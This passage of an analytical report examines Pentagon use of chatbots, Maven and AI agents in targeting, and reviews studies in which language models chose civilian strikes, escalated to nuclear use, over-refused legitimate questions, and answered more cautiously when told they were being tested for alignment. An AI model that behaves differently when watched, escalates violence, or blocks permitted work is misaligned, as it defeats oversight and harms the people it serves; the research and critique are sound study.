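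A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division gave every staff section its own chatbots, trained on military doctrine, and took them to a large exercise in Louisiana in April 2026. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, described the results in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). The brigade could send its battalions a first warning of a new mission in under half an hour, and the battalions had their defensive orders finished 72 hours ahead. Over ten days, its intelligence section used AI to process more than 25,000 reports of sightings from drones and other sources.

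Locating the enemy from such reports is part of finding targets, so this is the closest documented case of chatbot use moving from staff paperwork toward targeting. It is limited evidence about GenAI.mil because it was an exercise and Bell did not identify the platform the brigade used.

Bell's staff also refused to let AI develop courses of action, the alternative plans a commander chooses from, because "large language models don't really understand three-dimensional space". A realistic exercise is a good place to learn this limit, because someone who has used a chatbot only for award packages, and found it reliable, could trust it too much in a planning cell.

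### Legal advice from a chatbot

Soldiers can also ask GenAI.mil what the law of armed conflict permits. The best-documented case involves the general chatbot rather than an agent built for legal guidance. According to Futurism, a Reddit user posted a screenshot of a question about a missile strike on a boat. In the scenario, two survivors cling to the wreckage, and the user orders a second missile to kill them. The chatbot answered that the order was "unambiguously illegal" and that a service member would have to disobey it. A military source who asked a similar question for another news outlet, SAN, got a similar answer.

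The answer was sound, but the question was easy because the law on killing helpless survivors is among the clearest parts of the law of war. Harder cases depend on facts that a chatbot on an unclassified network would usually lack, such as how many civilians are in a building and how much destroying it would matter.

Army Recognition, a trade publication, suggested that an artillery cell could use GenAI.mil to combine targeting guidance, rules of engagement and airspace limits into one readable brief. This use is still only a suggestion, but it would be a step into targeting, because people would fire based on the summary, and an omitted restriction could get someone killed. Users are documented to have asked the chatbot legal questions, but relying on its answers in a real strike remains only a possibility.

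### Agents in combat units

The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* promotes the tool to operators for after-action reports, to analysts for turning images into memos, and to comptrollers for financial data. Some of the most popular agents draft "staff estimates", which are formal assessments of what an operation will require. Commanders use these estimates to plan operations, although writing one looks like office work.

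The department is also taking agents directly to combat units. A GenAI.mil Task Force has placed technical experts in the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps at Fort Bragg, where they use agents to cut some workflows from days to minutes, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). It is unclear which workflows these are, and they could range from leave requests to fire plans.

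Soldiers already build their own tools on Maven, the targeting platform, and on Vantage, the Army's data platform. DefenseScoop reported on one from the 82nd Airborne and another, VECTOR, meant to help soldiers prepare for promotion boards. The Army withdrew VECTOR for a compliance review and said the tool had never had access to the sensitive records it was described as using. Staff had apparently relied on the tool's own description, which is an unreliable way to find out what a planning tool contains.

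Agents' move into operational staff work is documented. The military also plans to use agents for targeting through the strategy's Agent Network, a separate project from GenAI.mil. It is not yet known whether agents that soldiers built on GenAI.mil will also be used for targeting.

Officials say they have safeguards. One told Breaking Defense that the agents' Level 5 authorization demonstrates "rigorous security controls" for handling information, and another praised the department's testers. But that authorization covers only data security, so an approved agent could still leave a fuel requirement out of a staff estimate. Testers also probably could not have examined 103,000 agents one by one in five weeks. A Google manager told AFCEA that the agents he sees are mostly administrative and low-risk, and that people review their output. However, colleagues can share agents, and military staff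 often change jobs every two or three years, so someone may inherit an agent from a predecessor who knew its weak points but never wrote them down.

### AI that helps decide what is secret

On October 5, 2026, Feinberg issued a memo ordering a trial in which AI will help manage the classification of information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). A small deployment of an Air Force system, the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), is to begin within six months. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, the first rulings on whether information is secret and at what level. Until now, specially designated officials have made those rulings.

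The Pentagon did not immediately answer when reporters asked which AI models ACME uses, and Lawrence's account does not connect it to GenAI.mil. But a document's classification label determines which networks may hold it, and therefore which AI tools and people can use it. If ACME mistakenly marked the location of a radar site as unclassified, a clerk could legitimately paste it into an office chatbot. Classifying the location too highly could keep it from an ally whose aircraft were about to fly past the site.

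People already make both mistakes. The Air Force has complained of high error rates and frequent over-classification, and the department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought automation could help, since much of the material isn't very sensitive. But he warned that AI could also misclassify information faster than people do. He also warned that an adversary can piece together a secret from several documents that are harmless on their own. A system that checks each document separately could label every one correctly and still expose the secret.

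The trial is planned, and it might affect targeting through the information that reaches targeting staff and their tools, even if ACME's own models never processed a target list.

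## Maven Smart System: a targeting platform that took on budgets and logistics

Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI platform for targeting. Its builders began with drone video and artillery, and officials now want it to cover supplies, readiness and budgets. The Pentagon is expanding GenAI.mil in the opposite direction, from paperwork to use by combat units.

### From drone video to every command

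In 2011 Drew Cukor, later Project Maven's first director, helped bring Palantir's data software to American forces in Afghanistan. The software had 250 users within eight weeks, according to the national security publication Lawfare. It combined records from different sources, which once showed that troops had raided the same place at least 20 times.

Cukor later proposed using AI to search drone footage, which the military was collecting faster than analysts could watch it. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to do this. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. Project Maven is still the name of the wider program, which includes models that recognize objects in images. Maven Smart System is the software people use to work with the results. People often call both "Maven".

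*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, in a test that did not go especially well. By 2022 the corps had made it central to its targeting. The Army also connected Maven to the systems that carry out attacks. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* describes a 2020 test in which Maven sent fire orders to a rocket launcher. By 2023 Maven was generating artillery missions in Qatar during real operations.

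A 2024 contract extended the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Every combatant command had it by early 2026. In March, Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record by the end of the fiscal year (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that he wanted stable funding for it.

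### From a sensor feed to a strike

Maven gathers drone video, satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Computer-vision models trained to recognize particular kinds of objects scan the imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst then confirms or corrects the label.

In the department's public demonstrations, which CSIS describes, a user next selects one of these detections as a target. An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel needs and time to strike. The user chooses one, orders the strike from the same screen, and then watches the sensor feeds to judge the damage.

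Headquarters plan a large campaign more slowly. Defense One, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi, describes a sequence that starts when a commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A weaponeer matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff send orders to the units.

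Maven shortens some of these stages. But a target in a campaign plan can come from an old database entry, and then nobody needs a computer-vision model to find it. An analyst who checks labels on live video may never see that entry.

### What the language model adds

The language model works through a separate Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Users can upload documents to one of its tools, Maven Threads, and ask questions about them. Another, Agent Studio, provides assistants that can draw on the organization's own information. A third, Maven Logic, lets people without coding skills build and test functions that use a language model.

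Palantir has published an example of a vision model and a language model working together. An outside company's AI detected objects, Maven imported the detections, and an agent answered questions about them in ordinary language. If the vision model labels a fuel truck as a missile launcher, the language model may write a fluent but wrong account of a missile unit. The language model can also misreport correct detections. Analysts would catch the first mistake by looking at the image and the second by comparing the summary with the list of detections, so approving one output does not validate the other.

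Accounts of the Iran war often blur the difference between Maven and its language model, which was Claude until the Pentagon replaced it this year. The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets, but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Times account is more likely, partly because CSIS gives a number similar to The Decoder's for all the targets that American forces struck with Maven's help. The Decoder seems to have credited Claude with the whole platform's output.

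### Logistics, readiness and budgets

Faster targeting uses up ammunition faster. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units with AI-assisted targeting will soon run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. They think software like Maven could help, but they see the data as the main obstacle because much of it sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

Stanley, the department's AI chief, said the Iran war had shown the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. That September 2026 article lists logistics, readiness, supply chain and budget data among the uses the Pentagon is finding for Maven, but says the department "is working to include" several of them. On September 22, Stanley called connecting supply chains all the way back to procurement "a challenge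 that we are actually attacking right now", Harper reported. The expansion has begun but is unfinished, and officials have not described anyone preparing a budget in Maven.

The spread to new users is easier to document. US European Command and CDAO turned Maven into a shared system for staff from different directorates, according to Stanley. The Marine Corps added an AI tool for operational reports in June (Terrill, 2026, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*). By October it had opened the platform to all of its commands and organizations (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). That appears to include offices that do no targeting.

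Stanley told Congress in May that the question was now how to extend this kind of AI-enabled warfare to more than three million users. GenAI.mil is meant for about the same number of people, so under those plans a payroll clerk could eventually have access to both systems.

This is capability spillover from targeting into administration. Maven is taking in supply data because its success at targeting created a supply problem, whereas GenAI.mil spread from office work into planning because staff already had its chatbots on their computers.

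### Foreign disclosure on a targeting platform

Maven's best-documented office function is Machine-Assisted Disclosure, which staff use to track disclosure policy and process requests to share intelligence with other countries. It also automatically sends releasable material to allies' networks and includes the language-model policy library mentioned earlier. Foreign disclosure is notoriously slow, so automating even part of it could get intelligence to an ally while it is still useful.

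Unlike a targeter, a disclosure officer must decide whether information is safe to share. Even an accurate photograph can be unsafe because it reveals how much detail an American satellite can capture. A language model that summarizes enemy positions well may still misread an exception in a disclosure agreement, and automatic distribution leaves people less time to notice the mistake.

Little public evidence shows how work changes when administrative staff and targeters share an interface, but the design suggests some effects. A planner could see that a missile is scarce before assigning it to a strike. The supply officer's stock entry would then affect the choice of weapon, perhaps within minutes, even if the officer still thinks of it as bookkeeping. If engineers also put stock levels into the ranking algorithm, it could favor a plentiful bomb over a scarce one with a smaller blast. Someone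 would have to decide how much weight to give stock levels and blast size, and a logistics office and a lawyer would probably choose differently.

People who share an interface can have different permissions. The department could let a budget analyst read munitions totals without seeing targets, or let a targeter see stock levels without being able to change them. Such permissions would prevent many accidents, but they would not correct a wrong number that both people are allowed to see.

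### Staff, strikes and users

The best-known measure of Maven's efficiency comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps. In exercises, a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. CSIS places the comparison in the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date it to 2022. The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it doesn't measure how often either cell picked the wrong target. The figure of 20 also covers only the people in the cell, so it would leave out engineers elsewhere who kept the software and data working.

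CSIS credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before the platform. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a similar number but attributes it to the joint American and Israeli attack. Stanley said in September that the total had reached 13,000 in 38 days. That is about 320 targets a day after the first day, a third of the opening pace.

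The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available and how much planning came before the war, so Maven can't account for all of it. O'Connor reports that by July the head of Central Command had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

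Officials' claims about speed vary as well. In the same written statement, Stanley credited Maven and the War Data Platform with cutting targeting "from days into seconds" and said the time to synchronize targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. The two claims may describe different steps, since a search that takes seconds can be part of a process that takes hours.

The user counts don't fit together either.

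| Date | Users | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 20,000 | Reported count | CSIS |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | Statement by deputy undersecretary James Mazol | Harper |
| May 2026 | Over 50,000 | Testimony to Congress | Stanley |
| Spring 2026 | About 80,000 | Estimate based on Palantir's claim that users double every six months | CSIS |
| September 2026 | Over 100,000 | Statement by Mazol | Harper |

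Taken literally, the January and May numbers would mean Maven gained hardly any users in the first weeks of the war. Yet Stanley also testified to a fourfold increase in users, without giving the starting point. Stanley was probably using an old total. The officials also don't say how many people use Maven every day.

### Accuracy and errors

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without a loss of rigor, but it gives no error rate to support this. *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, a Spanish version of a Military Times story republished by Argentina's defense university (UNDEF), cites specialists who say that Maven correctly identifies objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts.

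Those percentages measure object recognition, not the share of strikes that hit the wrong place. Accuracy also changes with the sensor, the weather and the object, and developers may have improved the models since. The comparison does show why analysts need to check the yellow boxes. A tool that is wrong more often than a person can still be useful if it finds things nobody would have had time to look for and someone then checks them.

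In spring 2026, a false intelligence report circulated across the military, saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The military began preparing a response, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Sources said that AI had been used for the report. The incident is evidence about the risks of AI in intelligence work during the war, but it is not a documented failure of Maven.

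Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties in past cases often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies existing procedures can repeat those mistakes faster. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterward. He also said militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm.

### The Minab school strike

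On February 28, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. An American official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit. The Pentagon still had not released its findings in late November.

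The school building once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite images show that a wall separating it from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the target data, apparently missed the change. The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times investigation, says an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the military's systems were not connected and nobody saw the note.

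Accounts differ on whether the people who reviewed the target had reason to doubt it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* suggests that reviewers with outdated information had little cause for suspicion unless they compared old and new satellite images. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says three sources told CNN that staff had ignored repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The alerts were part of the Pentagon's "target-development platform", which may or may not be Maven.

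Nobody has publicly established that AI caused the strike. The New York Times reported that investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and Central Command declined to discuss AI's role while the investigation continued. Semafor's sources blamed people, while O'Connor, summarizing later media reports, lists over-reliance on AI among the reported causes, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

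The original error was an outdated record. Claude can't have created it, because the building changed years before the military put Claude on classified networks. AI could still have contributed by moving the school up a priority list or by helping staff process so many targets that they skipped checks. Defense One argues that targeting had become faster than people could verify it. The reported alerts fit that explanation, but a rushed headquarters could have made the same mistake without AI.

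The 2019 note also complicates the case against shared platforms, because the warning might have reached the planners if the analyst's database had been connected to their system. The same connection would have spread the old record, so it would have helped only if the system showed the conflict and someone had the time and authority to remove the target. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

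### Whether people draw up the target lists "independent of AI"

In June 2026, Emil Michael said that target lists are developed "independent of AI," which is hard to reconcile with what other officials have said about the war. He credited the lists to a very sophisticated group of people and said AI advises on when to strike.

A month earlier, Stanley had told Congress that Maven and the War Data Platform "enabled U.S. forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets". The two statements could both be true, because people could have selected all 13,000 while software gathered the evidence, matched weapons and sped up the orders. But *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials also said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Even if people wrote the original list, software that moves a building from the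 bottom to the top affects whether and when anyone attacks it.

Michael's claim is most plausible for fixed sites that analysts listed before the war, or if he meant only language models. It is much less plausible for targets found during the fighting. Stanley testified that Project Maven was originally meant to alert analysts when objects of interest appeared in drone video. If an analyst adds one of those objects to a list, a human has made the decision, but with help from AI. Michael's remark is best read as a claim about who makes the final decision.

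### Agents that offer target options

In the same month, the department launched Agent Network, the battle-management project in its January AI strategy. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The project builds on Palantir's work for Maven and on software that a newer company, Lumbra, makes to coordinate AI agents.

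The department says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That leaves the final decision to a commander, but an agent that reduces hundreds of possibilities to three has already made most of the choices. A commander can reject all three and still never learn of a better option, such as waiting. The department promises rigorous testing "throughout development and fielding", so some of the testing will happen after units have started using the agents.

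Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites a mathematical objection from Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so Sikka argues that it will make things up when a task needs more. But an agent can work in many steps and use ordinary software for calculations such as flight times. Sikka's objection is a good reason not to trust a single quick answer, but it does little to show that agents can't do this work.

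Oversight may be a harder problem. A Pentagon intelligence security official with no direct role in Agent Network welcomed letting staff build their own agents, but told Defense One that tracking each agent's performance was a major challenge and that governing them all would be nearly impossible.

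## What tests of general-purpose models show about their use in targeting

The Pentagon has promised rigorous testing for Agent Network, but many well-known tests of language models measure factual recall, reasoning or coding. A high score on one of them is weak evidence of how well a model would perform at targeting, because a test result applies to the task, data, users and surrounding system used in the test.

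### What a test result covers

Summarizing intelligence is a different task from answering a question about a housing allowance, and it uses different data. A clerk who knows the allowance rules will probably catch a mistake about them, but a tired watch officer who is new to the region may pass along a mistake in an intelligence summary. The model may also behave differently once engineers connect it to a search tool, a database or software that can send orders.

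*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and argues that AI agents weaken the assumptions behind them. One assumption is that testers can sort situations into classes and try an example from each. In one illustration, an agent proposes to reassign two units. The first is a maintenance unit that would move between support areas. The second is screening the main attack, and moving it would expose the attackers when they are most vulnerable. A tester who treats both as "unit reassignments" might check only the harmless one and approve the whole class.

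Testers also assume that a result stays valid until someone changes the system, although an agent that remembers earlier sessions can behave differently a month later under the same version number. Richard and colleagues worked from public documents and ran no experiments, so classified programs may handle these problems better than the public record suggests.

### False alarms when targets are rare

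A change in the data can make a good classifier unreliable even if the classifier stays the same. In an invented example, a program looks at vehicles and flags missile launchers. It flags 98 percent of real launchers (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 98 percent of other vehicles (its specificity). The table shows its results for 10,000 vehicles.

| | Half are launchers | One in 100 is a launcher |
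|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 5,000 | 100 |
| Launchers it flags | 4,900 | 98 |
| Other vehicles | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Other vehicles it flags | 100 | 198 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 98% | About 33% |

If *p* is the share of launchers among all the vehicles, the share of alarms that are right is

(sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

Developers have good reason to put many launchers in a test set, since they can't measure sensitivity well with only a few. But a commander who reads "98 percent" may use the program over a city where nearly every vehicle is a truck or a bus.

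Human review reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. A reviewer who dismissed nine in ten of the false alarms and kept every real one would still approve about 20 false alarms along with the 98 real ones, so roughly one in six approved targets would be wrong. The same arithmetic applies whether a language model searches messages for signs of an enemy fighter or invoices for signs of fraud, but a false alarm about an invoice usually leads only to a phone call.

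The example is also optimistic because it holds sensitivity and specificity fixed. Both can fall when the weather, the sensor or the enemy's camouflage differs from those in the test.

### "Red Lines and Grey Zones"

*Mind the Gap* (2024), by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, was the first paper to set out in full the worry about commercial models in targeting. They argued that the debate about dangerous uses of AI had focused on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected intelligence, surveillance and target selection, where militaries were already using AI. They also warned that personal data in commercial models could help someone find targets, and that such models give attackers new ways into military systems. Their argument concerned policy and security, and they did not test which targets a model would choose.

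*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports that kind of experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six fictional nations in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. On each turn, a nation chose up to three actions from a list of 30, and another prompt was used to summarize the consequences for everyone. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

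The list included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian ones such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" sites such as a bridge or a power station. Here "dual-use" means that both civilians and soldiers use the site. International law has no such category, and an attacker must decide whether the site is a military objective. Drinkall then calculated four measures:

- The Civilian Target Rate is the average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation. Any number above zero is a "red line", because the law requires attackers to distinguish civilian objects from military ones.
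- The Dual-use Target Rate is the same average for dual-use sites. These strikes fall in a "grey zone", since they may be lawful but need careful judgment about civilian harm.
- The Mean Simulated Non-combatant Casualty Value is the average number of civilian deaths assigned to the civilian and dual-use strikes a model chose.
- The Max Simulated Non-combatant Casualty Value takes the single most harmful of those strikes in each simulation and averages the results.

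Drinkall based each target's casualty number on three real attacks from the previous ten years. The numbers range from 5 for a bridge to 210 for a hospital and 221 for a residential area. The idea of using such a number comes from American practice, in which the defense secretary or the president must approve a strike expected to kill more than a set number of civilians. That threshold was reportedly 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

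| Measure | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Mean casualty value, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Mean casualty value, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

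The differences between models are less certain than the table suggests. Only LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 had a statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes. LLaMA-3.1 scored significantly higher than GPT-4o on both casualty measures. The models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes.

Region mattered less than the choice of model. It had no significant effect on strikes on civilian targets, but it did affect attacks on dual-use sites for two models. Compared with its rate in the South China Sea, Gemini-2.5 attacked these sites 1.8 times as often in the Middle East and 1.6 times as often in Eastern Europe, while LLaMA-3.1 attacked them about 1.5 times as often in Eastern Europe.

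For all three models, the casualty value rose as the conflict went on. A test limited to the opening move would not have shown this, and headquarters that use AI for planning would probably consult it over many rounds.

In each simulation, six nations could each take up to three actions on each of 14 turns, for a maximum of 252, so even LLaMA-3.1's civilian strikes were under 2 percent of the maximum. That rate is still alarming for an act as plainly wrong as bombing a refugee camp. But half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression, and no lawyer or commander could reject a model's choice. The casualty numbers are useful for comparing models, but not for predicting deaths.

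A larger difference from real targeting is that the list identified each target for the model. Drinkall measured whether a model would attack a known hospital. The school in Minab was apparently in the target data as part of a military compound, so a model that never chose a civilian target in this simulation could still have recommended striking it.

### Newer models and the law of war

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. Compliance scores, the share of legal constraints that a model's recommendations respected, ranged from 92 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 percent for Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 88.5 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 85 percent. The large models erred mostly in close judgments about proportionality,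 while the small ones often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning the hospitals' legal protection.

These results suggest that the best recent models recognize most legal constraints when a scenario contains the relevant facts, but that the remaining errors are too common to leave unchecked. They don't replace Drinkall's results, because the two tests measure different things.

The scores deserve some suspicion because the three language models that did the grading (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) were also among the models being graded. Military law experts wrote the checklists they used.

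Li and colleagues also scored the tactical quality of the recommendations from 0 to 1. Claude's score fell from 0.94 in open terrain to 0.80 in cities, and DeepSeek's from 0.85 to 0.64. An average over all terrain would therefore overstate the quality of recommendations for cities, where there are the most civilians.

The researchers then compressed the small models by storing their internal numbers less precisely, a common way to fit a model onto cheaper hardware. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 percent. Approval of a model that runs in a data center therefore shouldn't extend to a compressed copy on a vehicle's computer, even if both have the same name.

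### What refusals measure

A model may also refuse to answer a military question. In *WARBENCH*, GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 percent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 percent, yet Claude had the better compliance score. The three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused scenarios set in the former Soviet Union that involved similar violence. Refusals seem to depend more on how sensitive the topic is than on the legal risk.

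Refusal rates also depend heavily on who writes the questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) comes from a company that makes military models. It reports that 31 public models refused between 26 and 98 percent of 221 questions, which Army veterans had written to be realistic but likely to provoke refusal. A planner can't rely on refusals as a safeguard if they stop legitimate questions and let unlawful recommendations through.

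### Escalation

The first research on escalation used models that are now several generations old. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues ran simulated crises with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated early on, with occasional violent or nuclear outliers. Xu and colleagues found something similar in 12 newer models in 2025, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

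The 2026 experiments confirm that models can escalate, but they give very different impressions of how often. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action. GPT-5.2 used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and Claude in 86 percent. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing.

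Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to choose between fixed options in 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers about escalation. The models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of those answers, depending on the model.

GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments. Some of the gap between its results arises because a game offers many chances to use a weapon. If each turn carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, a 16-turn game, about the average length in Payne's tournament, would include nuclear use about 28 percent of the time. The rest of the gap probably comes from the game itself, which gave the model an opponent, a history and something to lose.

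Deadlines seem to have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Still, a headquarters that tests a model without time pressure should hesitate to assume it will behave the same way an hour before a strike.

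Repeating a question can change the answer too. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the answer options in random order, and all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model's five answers to the same prompt included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. Two planning staffs could therefore give the same model the same facts and receive conflicting advice.

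### Whether results carry over

Jensen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether a model's tendencies carry over from one kind of decision to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. The models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, a difference that may partly reflect those states' real policies. If a tendency doesn't carry over between two branches of nuclear policy, there is little reason to expect a tendency seen in office work to appear in targeting.

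General ability seems to carry over better. In *WARBENCH*, the models kept the same ranking for tactical quality in every kind of terrain, and the large models also did better on the law. A model that reads a long contract accurately will probably read a long intelligence report better than a weak model would. An office test can therefore help a military rule out poor models, but it can't show how often a good one will recommend the wrong building as a target.

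The wording of a test can make a model look more restrained. Chupilkin (2026, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*) asked 20 recent models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompts varied five facts, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Half of the prompts also began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". That sentence lowered the average answer from 20.7 to 7.3, and the average fell for all 20 models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it dropped from about 27 to almost zero.

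The factor with the largest effect on the answers also changed. It was the chance of success for 17 models without the sentence, and civilian victims for 12 models with it. This was mainly because success and public support counted for less. The models as a group did not clearly give civilian deaths more weight.

Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. Few evaluators would use such a blunt sentence, but a safety questionnaire can reveal its purpose in subtler ways. Military testers would learn more from prompts that look like a staff officer's ordinary work, mixed in with real requests.

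### Thirty days from release to deployment

In the Department of War's January 2026 strategy, Hegseth ordered CDAO to arrange with vendors for the newest models to reach the force within 30 days of public release. Meeting that schedule is to be a "primary procurement criterion". He wrote that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old". That concern is fair when a newer model may fix its predecessor's known faults.

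In another passage, Hegseth calls for a "wartime approach to blockers" and tells the department to eliminate blockers to data sharing, security approvals, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification", among other things. He may have meant obstacles that slow testing, or he may have meant that testing is itself an obstacle. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favors the second reading, although he did not order the department to stop testing.

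Automated tests can fit into 30 days. Jensen and colleagues needed about 47,600 answers from each model, which software can collect and sort without a staff exercise. Rerunning the same legal, intelligence and logistics questions after an update could show within days whether any answers had become worse. Trials with trained staff take longer because planners have to learn the tool, use it under pressure and compare their results with those of a staff working without it.

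Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined the written rules by following an imaginary targeting program through the Pentagon's process for buying software. They compared it with an imaginary flight-planning program that used no machine learning. The rules gave the targeting program a workable basis for testing, including AI test guidance that CDAO published in 2024. But they were weak or silent on three questions that a 30-day cycle would raise every month: what should trigger retraining, how to trace a model's origins, and what to do when its performance drifts.

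The study covers planning documents and doesn't show how program offices behave. It also notes that generative AI increasingly arrives through licenses and platform contracts, as GenAI.mil did, rather than through the kind of dedicated program it traced.

### Who is left to test

Operational testing checks whether ordinary users can make a system work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees it for major weapons, independently of the people who buy them. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46. He said a review had found redundant and nonessential functions that got in the way of fielding the best systems quickly.

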